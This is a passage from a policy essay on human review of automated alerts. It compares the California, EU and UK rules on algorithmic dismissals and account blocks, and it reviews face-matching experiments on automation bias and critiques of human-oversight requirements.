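The calculation also leaves out less drastic options. For a suspected detour, Uber could hold back the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working. For a failed selfie, it could ask for another in better light and then offer a video call, blocking new trips only until someone answers. Low ratings hardly ever justify an instant block, because they build up over many trips, so a person has plenty of time to read the complaints first. A report of violence can justify one, whatever the driver's average rating.

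A suspension also needs a deadline for review. If checking a fraud alert takes 20 minutes, a driver who is suspended for three days spends nearly all of that time waiting in a queue, and the company controls how long that queue is. In a dispute over money, the account should be restored automatically when the deadline passes. Automatic restoration would be risky when the driver may be an impostor, so the suspension could continue, but the company should compensate him for the delay if he turns out to be who he said he was. The driver also needs to know at once which trip or photograph caused the alert, while he still has the passenger's message or remembers the closed road that could explain it.

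Paying wrongly blocked drivers would compensate them and give companies with bad alerts or slow reviewers a reason to improve. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 blocks a month, and each one makes the driver lose five hours of work at €20 an hour. If 10% of the blocks are wrong, the platform owes €10,000, and if 60% are wrong, it owes €60,000. A company that trusts its alerts would expect to pay little. When a reviewer clears a block, the platform should also remove it from the driver's record, because several false alerts could later look like a pattern of fraud.

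An automatic block may still be unlawful in the EU. The lower court in Amsterdam thought in 2021 that a temporary block had too little lasting effect to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Dutch data protection authority (AP) has now fined Uber partly for temporary blocks. The AP has the better argument when a block costs a driver days of pay, because the driver still owes rent even if the account is later restored. A ten-minute pause for a second selfie probably doesn't affect a driver significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The EU's platform work rules leave less room for such distinctions because they require a human to make any decision to restrict or suspend a worker's account. Member states must put those rules into national law by 2 December 2026.

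## Laws that say what the human reviewer must do

The Uber rulings depended on whether a person had taken any real part in decisions about drivers. The judges and regulators gave much less detail about what that person should have read or how long a proper review would take. Laws passed since 2024 in the EU, the UK and California say more about what the reviewer must do, but the required tasks differ from law to law.

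An invented case shows the differences. A night guard works alone at a warehouse desk under a ceiling camera that records no sound. Software flags him as asleep from 3:10 to 3:18 a.m. because his head is down. In the morning a manager opens the alert, watches a 30-second clip of the guard bent over the desk, and clicks "approve". The review takes two minutes, and the company dismisses the guard that afternoon. Nobody asks him what happened or opens the radio log, which shows that he answered a call at 3:14.

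### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce scores, labels or recommendations that assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. A camera system that labels a guard "asleep" fits this definition.

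Under California's "No Robo Bosses Act", an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system. It may not rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision, and it must notify the employee and describe the data. These duties don't apply if it relies on the output less than that. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and says the courts will probably have to settle the meaning.

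A court could set the alert aside and consider whether the remaining evidence would justify the dismissal, much as the Kentucky judge did with the face match in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case. That test seems better than asking whether the company would have acted without the alert, because an alert can prompt a thorough investigation that turns up three witnesses. There is no other evidence in the guard's case, so the company relied at least primarily on the software. If the manager had clicked "approve" without opening the clip, the company would have relied solely on the software.

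Once someone shows that a company used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the law requires the company to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the company has to notify the employee only if it relied primarily on the system. If it wrongly decides that it didn't, it will send no notice, and the employee may never learn that there was a system to complain about.

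When the duty does apply, the company must give the guard a separate notice in plain language as it tells him he has lost his job. The notice must state that the company primarily relied on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must give him someone to contact. He can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data. The company could tell him that the software measured the position of his head for eight minutes, without showing him the footage.

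### Corroboration from the same camera

Under SB 947, the reviewer may rely on "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system) or on other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that reviewers must bring their own evidence. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's note for employers from before the signing, similarly tells managers that they will need to look at evaluations, files and interviews. That is good advice, but the enacted text doesn't require corroboration from outside the alert.

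Checking the system's own data can still be worthwhile. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a legislative analysis, describes cameras in delivery vans that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off. The software had misread good data, and a reviewer who watched the footage would presumably have seen the other car and corrected the error.

A second look doesn't help when the data leaves out the fact that matters. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, although her personnel file shows that she is on protected leave. The timecards are accurate, so a manager who rereads them will reach the same conclusion. The guard's manager has the same problem. In silent footage from above, a man talking into a radio with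 his head down looks the same as a man asleep, so the manager could watch all eight minutes and honestly confirm the alert.

The statute is also inconsistent about what the reviewer must corroborate. One clause refers to "the decision" and the next to "the ADS output". In the guard's case, the output is a finding that he was asleep, and the decision is to fire him. A manager could agree that he dozed off and still think a first lapse in six years deserves a warning. If courts read the law as requiring corroboration of only the output, a company could comply without anyone considering the penalty.

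### How the reviewer's task shrank

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947 replaced his broader SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The final text of SB 7, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2025), required the reviewer to compile and review other relevant information, "if any". SB 947 was stricter at first. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes the March version, which required an "independent investigation" whenever a system had assisted with a decision.

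| | SB 7, September 2025 | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance that triggers review | Primary | Any | Primary | Primary |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently and compile support | Investigate independently | Corroborate, using the system's data or other information |
| If the reviewer can't corroborate the output | No rule | Employer can't use it | Employer can't use it | Employer can't use it |
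| What the worker can get | Copy of 12 months of data | Copy, plus supporting evidence | Copy, plus supporting evidence | Description of the data |
| Contractors covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Workers can sue under it | No | Yes | No | No |

The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still listed the independent investigation requirement after a committee vote on 30 June, but the Legislature passed the final bill without it on 31 August. It was the only version of the reviewer's duty that would clearly have required the guard's manager to look for evidence other than the camera's.

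The enacted law, SB 947, has a search requirement that is easier to satisfy than SB 7's, but it is stricter in one way. Under SB 7, a reviewer could look for other information, find none, and let the dismissal go ahead. Under SB 947, the employer can't use an output that it can't corroborate, or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Legislators also narrowed whom the bill protects. Its successive summaries, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), show that they changed "worker" to "employee" and deleted "deactivation". The law therefore does not protect Uber drivers in California, whom the state treats as independent contractors.

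The enacted law may not even cover the man whose story the Senate committee used to explain the need for the bill. His entry pass stopped working, the company's systems then locked him out one by one, and he left the building under escort. His manager could do nothing. The firm took three weeks to discover that his previous manager, who had just been laid off, hadn't renewed his contract in a new computer system. By then he had missed three weeks' pay. The law excludes "identity and access management tools", which may include the entry pass. A program that closes accounts when contracts lapse may fall outside the law because it may involve no machine learning or data analysis. The law also wouldn't cover him if he was a contractor rather than an employee.

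### What the governor and employers objected to

Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but he thought SB 7 put "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also objected to its limits on customer ratings, which companies can use to reward good work, and wanted to first see how well new regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency worked.

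Those regulations define the reviewer's role well. They count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is closer to meaningful review than anything in SB 947. But the regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, and a company whose review doesn't meet the definition mainly owes people notice, access to information and a way to opt out or appeal. Newsom signed SB 947 less than a year after the veto, which left little time for evidence about the regulations to emerge.

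A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the March version would have required a full investigation regardless of whether a system contributed 1% or 99% of a decision. The objection has some merit. If scheduling software records that an employee was late and three colleagues saw her arrive late, investigating the software separately adds little. The coalition also feared that handing over supporting evidence would expose confidential interviews, and that lawsuits over small mistakes would be expensive for small firms. Legislators accepted most of these points by restoring "primarily", replacing the copy of the data with a description, and removing workers' right to sue.

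Uber and Lyft also objected that an earlier version of the bill would have barred them from relying primarily on customer ratings, even when reports of serious safety incidents came with them. This was a weaker argument, because a passenger's report of an assault is separate evidence from a star rating, and the limit on ratings did not stop a company from acting on the report. Local governments had a better case for excluding their unionised staff, who can often already challenge a dismissal under a collective agreement. The enacted law allows such agreements to waive its rules if they provide their own protection from algorithmic management.

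Supporters cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. A survey by a commercial résumé site is weak evidence of how common this is across the economy, though even a much lower rate would affect many people.

### What the EU AI Act requires of makers and users

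The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human review between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those that monitor workers' behaviour or help decide on dismissals, so the warehouse camera would normally count as one.

Article 14 applies mainly to the maker, who must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, though reviewers who are aware of it can still have it. An alert screen with a large "approve" button and no way to open the rest of the footage would fit poorly with these duties. But the article sets no minimum share of wrong alerts that reviewers must catch.

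Article 26 applies to the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. As the deployer, the warehouse company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them. If the instructions include a warning that a ceiling camera can mistake a bowed head for sleep, the manager should know that before approving anything.

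Neither article specifies what the manager must check before approving a dismissal, and a two-minute review wouldn't be a breach in itself. But the manager's workload could be a breach. A manager who receives 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, which would be strong evidence that the company hasn't provided the necessary support. The Act therefore protects the guard mostly through the conditions in which his manager works. A well-trained manager with plenty of time could still glance at the clip and approve the dismissal.

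These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including worker monitoring and remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A camera system installed in 2026 could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years.

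The camera itself is probably legal in both places. The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and California will have a similar ban from January 2027 under AB 1883, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Neither ban seems to apply, because sleep is a physical state rather than an emotion.

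### Two people for a face match, with exceptions

Article 14(5) is the most specific instruction to reviewers in the EU AI Act. It covers remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in which a system compares people with a database without their active involvement. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks.

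The word "separately" matters because if the second person sees that the first has already clicked "confirmed", the company has two names on the record but may have had only one real check. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggest that the system could log each verification automatically. They also allow the person operating the system to be one of the two.

If Jason Killinger had walked into a casino in an EU country where the rule was in force, two trained people would have had to confirm the match before guards stopped him. That might have helped, though he and the banned man evidently looked alike, and the rule doesn't require either reviewer to look at a driving licence.

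The exception to the two-person rule covers police work, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate for the use in question. A government might reasonably exempt a lone officer looking for a kidnapped child. But a country that uses the exception broadly would require two people to confirm a match before a shop turns away a suspected thief, and only one before police arrest him.

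Other parts of the Act still protect him. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a live or retrospective face search. This rule resembles the lead-only policies of American police departments, with the advantage of being law. Police could still get round it in the same way, by building a line-up around the match.

From December 2027, an EU casino will need two people to confirm a face match before it ejects a customer. This duty will not apply to a company that dismisses an employee over an alert about his behaviour. The sleeping guard therefore gets no second reviewer, because the software only classified what he was doing and the company already knew who he was.

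### A human decision for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get work through digital platforms such as delivery and taxi apps, whether or not they are employees. Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The AI Act has no rule this direct on dismissals. Unlike the directive, which expressly includes suspension, California's SB 947 covers "disciplinary" decisions without defining them, so it is unclear whether an unpaid suspension while someone checks an alert would count.

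Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. This protection is unusual, and it is useful because an employer may think that a reviewer who rejects many alerts is slowing the business down.

The directive also requires the platform to explain a restriction, suspension or termination to the worker in writing by the day it takes effect, and to provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate the worker.

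The guard would benefit only if he got his shifts through a qualifying platform. An ordinary employee of a security company doing the same job would have to rely on the general ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and on his country's dismissal law.

A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until his country has put it into national law. If some countries miss the deadline of 2 December 2026, the rights of a guard who works through a platform will depend on which country he works in.

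### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or other characteristics. The Act doesn't list what the reviewer must do, but ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

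Judged by the ICO's draft criteria, the guard's manager had the authority to change the outcome but looked at only a small part of the data. The test also concerns involvement in the decision to dismiss, and he seems to have considered only whether the man in the clip looked asleep. The company would probably fail the test unless he or someone else also considered the penalty.

Failing it has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British company may usually automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards the ICO lists, including a chance for the guard to respond. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as a face template used to identify him. The guard could therefore mention the radio call only after he had lost his job.

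Oddly, the test also removes these safeguards when a company reviews a case more carefully. If a manager spends an hour on the file and still reaches the wrong answer, the decision is no longer solely automated. The guard would then depend on ordinary employment law, which may give him a hearing or an appeal but was not written to deal with camera surveillance.

### Where the answers differ

The differences between the laws are clearer when the guard and the alert stay the same and only the review changes. The last column assumes that the guard works through a platform and that his country has adopted the directive.

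| What happens | California, SB 947 | UK | EU AI Act | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software dismisses him and nobody looks | Unlawful | Usually allowed, with safeguards | Not necessarily a breach if trained people oversee the system | Unlawful |
| Manager approves after a 30-second clip | Arguably enough | Probably not meaningful, so safeguards apply | Depends on training, authority and support | Arguably enough, but he gets reasons and a review |
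| Manager watches all the footage, considers the penalty and agrees | Enough | Probably meaningful, so no safeguards | Depends on training, authority and support | Enough, but he gets reasons and a review |
| Manager reads the radio log and rejects the alert, but a director dismisses him because of it | Unlawful | Probably a human decision, so no safeguards | May show that the manager lacked authority | A human decided, but he gets reasons and a review |

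In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would usually forbid the first of these dismissals even where the AI Act doesn't.

California's law helps most in the last row, because it is the only one of the four that expressly stops an employer from using an alert after its own reviewer has rejected it. The others require either a reviewer with enough authority or a human decision-maker, and a director can be that decision-maker. But California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the director could still dismiss the guard if he could show that the alert wasn't the main reason.

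Enforcement could matter as much as the wording. SB 947 carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that it gives workers no right to sue. The guard would have to persuade the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. Either can seek more than the penalty, including damages, but both have many other cases. Under the AI Act, a company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms, but none of the fine would go to the guard.

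The second and third rows are the most worrying because the manager acts in good faith, the guard was awake, and nobody checks the radio log. California's June draft would have required the manager to look for evidence like that. Of the rules that legislators adopted, the directive gives the guard the best chance of contesting the decision, since the written reasons should tell him when he was supposedly asleep. He could then point to the call at 3:14 and demand an answer within two weeks, though he might go unpaid while he waits.

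## What experiments show about people checking machine results

Lawmakers who require human review assume that a trained person with enough time can tell correct alerts from wrong ones. Psychologists have tested that assumption mostly with faces, because experimenters who know who is in each photograph can check every answer.

### Passport staff and lists of eight faces

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name. It returns a list of the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) rebuilt this task with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They tested 24 passport staff, 7 specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. Each person judged 180 lists of eight faces and had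 18 seconds for each list. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

The passport staff were right on 48.1% of the lists and the untrained people on 47.6%. The staff had worked at the passport office for about eight years on average, but those with longer service did no better. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the staff, and caught no fraud. An overall percentage is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer unless wrong matches and missed matches are also counted separately.

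The examiners scored 69.1%. When the applicant was in the list, they picked a wrong face about 20 percentage points less often than the others, but they overlooked the applicant just as often. Their advantage therefore mainly protects innocent people whose photographs appear in a search. With only seven examiners, the study couldn't show whether this advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability.

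The task was hard partly because the older photographs of adults were taken almost ten years earlier on average. The software had also selected the wrong faces from a database of more than a million because they resembled the applicant. Face-matching software has improved much since 2015, but a better search can also find more convincing lookalikes. The same problem weakens a line-up built around a face match.

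The comparison is difficult even when the person is present. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

### How a label changes the answer

A reviewer of alerts usually knows what the machine has decided before looking at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how this knowledge affects people's judgment. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces on paper and asked how certain they were that each pair showed one person. Some volunteers saw no label. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, supposedly the decision of a computer or of another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and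 half saw the other, so the labels contained no information about the faces.

| Label | Matching pairs called the same | Non-matching pairs called the same | Factor by which a "same" answer multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

The second row applies to people reviewing alerts, because an alert always amounts to the answer "same". In the worked example at the start, with 4 true alerts and 100 false ones, reviewers who performed like this would raise precision from 4% to only about 10%. The researchers chose difficult pairs, so reviewers might do better with ordinary alerts.

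Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such decisions, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes matching from non-matching pairs. Researchers calculate it as $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ and $F$ are the shares of matching and non-matching pairs that the person calls the same, and $z$ converts each share to a position on a normal curve. The criterion is how alike two faces must look before the person says "same". The labels clearly moved the criterion. Sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, a difference too small for this study to distinguish from chance.

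The volunteers apparently looked at the faces as carefully as before but accepted weaker resemblance when the label was "same". Telling reviewers to pay attention wouldn't correct this shift. It was modest, averaging 0.39 of a point on a seven-point scale, but reached about a full point for people near the middle of the scale, who were unsure.

Labels said to come from a human had the same effect as labels said to come from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment. Automation bias in this task may therefore be part of a wider tendency to favour an answer someone else has already given. That supports the EU's requirement that two reviewers verify a face match separately.

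### Better than alone, worse than the machine

Howard's labels were right half the time, while a good face matcher is right far more often. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments with 608 people in the UK. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 pairs. For the second set, some saw a machine's answer and knew that they should correct it when they thought it was wrong.

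In the first experiment the machine was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told participants so. The participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a comparison group without help stayed at 75%. The typical participant made about 21 mistakes alone and 14 with the machine's help, and would have made two by copying all of its answers.

The real algorithm got every pair right, so the researchers had to make up the machine's mistakes. At first they reversed its answers on the pairs that were hardest for it. In the last experiment, they gave one group a machine that was wrong on pairs that nearly everyone had judged correctly without help. They expected people to catch those errors and beat the machine, but the group reached only 83% accuracy, against 90.5% for the machine. Even on these easy pairs, a wrong answer from the machine lowered people's accuracy.

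But they did not follow the machine blindly. A machine that was right only 55% of the time did not change their accuracy, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" trials. People seem able to judge roughly how accurate a machine is, but they are much worse at telling which of its answers are wrong, which is what a reviewer has to do.

### Two judgments, or one judgment twice

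People and machines can do better together than either does alone. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared experts with algorithms and also combined their scores. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that combining one facial examiner's judgments with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. The test had only 20 pairs of faces, so such a team could still make mistakes. The result also may not apply to guards, who have seconds to decide, while examiners may have months.

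The examiners and the algorithm judged the faces independently, unlike the participants who saw a machine's answer first. To see why this matters, suppose an alert is as likely to be right as wrong, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's answer says "same" for 80% of right alerts and 20% of wrong ones. If the reviewer says "same", the odds that the alert is right rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%.

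If the reviewer instead sees the machine's answer and copies it half the time, they say "same" for 90% of right alerts and 60% of wrong ones. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so an alert they agree with is 60% likely to be right. The file still contains two matching judgments, as it would if the reviewer had not seen the machine's answer, but the reviewer's judgment is now partly a copy of the machine's.

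Combining scores, which researchers call fusion, also uses information about confidence that a yes-or-no answer discards. If an examiner is certain that two faces differ and the algorithm scores them just above its threshold for a match, a weighted average can come out as "different". A reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer has to weigh the two judgments by instinct, without knowing exactly how reliable either one is. Carragher and Hancock suggest testing fusion in working systems, while letting the person flag a gross error that the average might hide.

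Combining human and machine judgments works best when people and machines make different mistakes. Their mistakes partly overlap, because some faces are hard for both. A second opinion is therefore least useful for the lookalikes that are most likely to set off a false alert.

### Answering before the machine does

Organisations could try to preserve independence by making the reviewer answer first. Two recent studies tested versions of this, with less success than fusion.

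Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants answered and then saw the answer of a machine that was right 92.3% of the time. They could change their answer but couldn't look at the faces again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the machine's.

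Judging from the study's counts, participants changed their answers roughly half the time when the machine correctly contradicted them. When it wrongly contradicted them, they changed their answers about 30% to 45% of the time, depending on how long they had seen the faces. Even after committing to an answer, they could not reliably tell when to keep it.

People relied on the machine more when they had less viewing time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. The machine's help made up for much of the lost time, so final accuracy was 77.6% in the fastest condition and 79.8% in the slowest. People didn't accept the machine's errors significantly more often under time pressure, but each condition contained only two such errors, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

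In one of three experiments by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people in Germany answered first and saw the machine's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, just above the machine's 92.5%, but not significantly better than when they saw its answer from the start.

About 68 of every 1,000 decisions were still wrong. In 40 of these, the person rejected a correct answer from the machine, and in nine they accepted a wrong one. In the other 19, the person and the machine made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. If the person's mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, only about nine would have coincided.

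When the machine's result wrongly contradicted their first answer, these participants changed it only about 16% of the time, far less often than Hua's participants did. They were also much better at the task before getting any help, with about 88% of their first answers correct. Answering first may therefore work best for people who are already good at comparing faces.

In another experiment, 80 people could ask for the machine's answer, and did so on 27% of pairs. Those who hadn't asked did better on pairs the machine would have got wrong and worse on pairs it would have got right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

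### Scores, warnings, training and rare targets

An organisation can also change what the reviewer sees, who reviews the alerts, or how the reviewer learns. Researchers have tested some of these changes and recommended others without testing them.

| Change | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More years in the job | Tested on passport staff | No improvement |
| Specialist examiners | Tested | Better, but for unclear reasons |
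| Hiring reviewers by test score | Recommended | Large differences between people make it promising |
| Telling people to ignore the machine's answer | Tested | The answer still influenced them |
| Feedback on each decision | Tested | Can improve face matching, but can also increase reliance on the machine |
| Showing a similarity score | Tested | No reliable improvement |
| Explaining the machine's answer | Tested, mostly in other tasks | Mixed, and sometimes harmful |
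| Planting known matches among real cases | Recommended | No result yet on whether it improves decisions |

Similarity scores are the most disappointing of these, because they seem like a good way to show reviewers when the machine's answer is borderline. In Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, the machine's two wrong answers had the scores closest to its threshold, and people knew where the threshold was. Accuracy reached 87%, but the improvement over seeing the machine's answer without a score wasn't statistically significant. When Kokje's team let people request a score, people did so for about one pair in eight and then tended to reject correct answers. The researchers think people asked when they already doubted the machine, and seeing the score didn't settle their doubts.

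A stated accuracy rate also affects how much people trust a machine, but doesn't help them find its errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 participants, mostly students, that a machine was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The machine was the same each time and was right on about 93% of pairs. The lower figure made people do worse when the machine was right and relatively better when it was wrong. A warning that reduces trust in every answer will prevent some false accusations, but it will also make reviewers reject more correct alerts.

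People who trust automation more tend to gain more from an accurate face matcher, according to the Kokje team's summary of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock. Training that teaches only suspicion could therefore make people worse at reviewing an accurate system's results. Instructions alone may not change reviewers' behavior much. In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed the labels on face pairs even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

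There is better evidence that feedback and discussing faces in groups improve face matching. But Fysh and Bindemann's participants relied on the machine more after a run of correct answers with feedback, and then made more mistakes when it was wrong. Feedback for reviewers should probably include cases in which the machine fails. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into real workloads to measure how many of them reviewers catch. Inserting known false alerts could measure how many of those reviewers catch, though this still needs testing.

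Choosing better reviewers may achieve more than instructing average ones. Carragher and Hancock note that the passport officers in the 2014 study ranged from 57% to 95% correct. If those differences persist at work, assigning the best reviewers to alerts could raise accuracy without changing the software. An employer would need to retest the top scorers, because their scores partly reflect luck.

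People can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Half of White's lists contained the applicant, but by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer checking 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people missed more mismatched faces when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches.

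People are more likely to miss what they rarely see. Metropolitan Police officers rarely see a false alert, so they risk accepting one as correct. School safety staff in Baltimore County may be more at risk of cancelling an alert that shows a real gun, because they rarely see one. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that a face matcher can help people with rare mismatches. This finding is encouraging for passport checks but less so for alert review, where the rare event the reviewer has to catch may be the machine's mistake.

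### From the laboratory to the guard's desk

Most of these participants were members of the public working online for a small payment, and their mistakes had no consequences for them or anyone else. Professionals may take more care, but the passport staff in White's study did no better than untrained people, so professional status alone doesn't guarantee better checking.

A casino guard who compares a customer with the picture on an alert is doing a task like the one in the experiments. Unlike the participants, he can also ask for a name and look at a driving licence. But he may also face an angry customer and a manager who expects action. The experiments probably underestimate what he could find out and leave out much of the pressure not to check.

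White's candidate list is the closest comparison to a detective's work, but it better matches the analyst's job. Robert Dillon's case depended on what the detective did over more than seven months after receiving one name. None of these studies tested whether a person with a name and a witness goes on to look for evidence against the suspect.

The face-matching experiments apply even less directly to the manager reviewing the sleeping guard, because he isn't comparing faces. He might well be swayed by an "asleep" label when a silent clip is unclear, since Howard's volunteers were swayed most when they were unsure. How often he would wrongly approve a dismissal is unknown. An employer shouldn't use the face-matching percentages to estimate its own error rate, but they are a good reason to measure it.

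### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the checking these policies require. An agency can still answer criticism of a faulty tool by pointing to the person who reviews its output, so the oversight requirement makes the tool look acceptable without fixing it.

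Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewer. He also wants the public to be able to examine the justification and the evidence, and a democratic body to approve them before the agency adopts the tool.

The face-matching studies support much of Green's argument. Some lawmakers expect ordinary reviewers to catch the rare errors of an accurate machine, but Carragher and Hancock's participants couldn't do this reliably even on easy pairs. Some people do better. White's examiners far outperformed the passport staff, and in the Kokje team's study of stated accuracy, 30 of the 94 participants scored higher than the machine on the pairs they judged without it, though luck probably helped some of them. Green would accept that this is a reason to test reviewers before relying on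 them.

Defenders of these tools can also say that he sets the wrong standard. Carragher and Hancock's participants were less accurate than the machine but more accurate than they had been without it, so a passport office might gain from an accurate face matcher even if its staff oversee it badly. This argument works when someone would have compared the faces anyway, but it is much weaker for a live camera, which scans thousands of passers-by whom no officer would otherwise have checked against a list.

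The best reply to Green's criticism is that a reviewer can also check evidence outside the picture. The police officer in Reno was holding a valid driving licence, and the detective in Florida had a suspect who lived more than 300 miles away. Neither man needed unusual skill with faces to find a serious reason for doubt. Green's criticism applies fully to a reviewer who sees only two photographs and a score, but less to one who must look for outside evidence and has the power to stop the action. The Reno and Florida cases also show that having such evidence isn't enough, so this kind of review needs testing too.

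A legal duty to have human review can also expose a bad tool instead of excusing it. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show that its reviewers had any real influence, and in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal did not accept officers' checks as a substitute for finding out whether the software was biased. Both courts asked for something close to the evidence Green wants, but only after someone had sued. An agency that is never sued can keep citing a reviewer it has never tested.

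## Who answers when a wrong alert is acted on

Robert Dillon sued over the Florida face search that led to his arrest. The people and agencies involved each pointed to someone else. The deputy who arrested him at home in Fort Myers told him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". According to the ACLU's amended complaint, police in Jacksonville Beach replied that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that going ahead is "solely their decision". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the FACES database, said that liability "rests solely" with the officer who found probable cause, which contradicts the Jacksonville Beach police's claim.

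### Six parties and their defences

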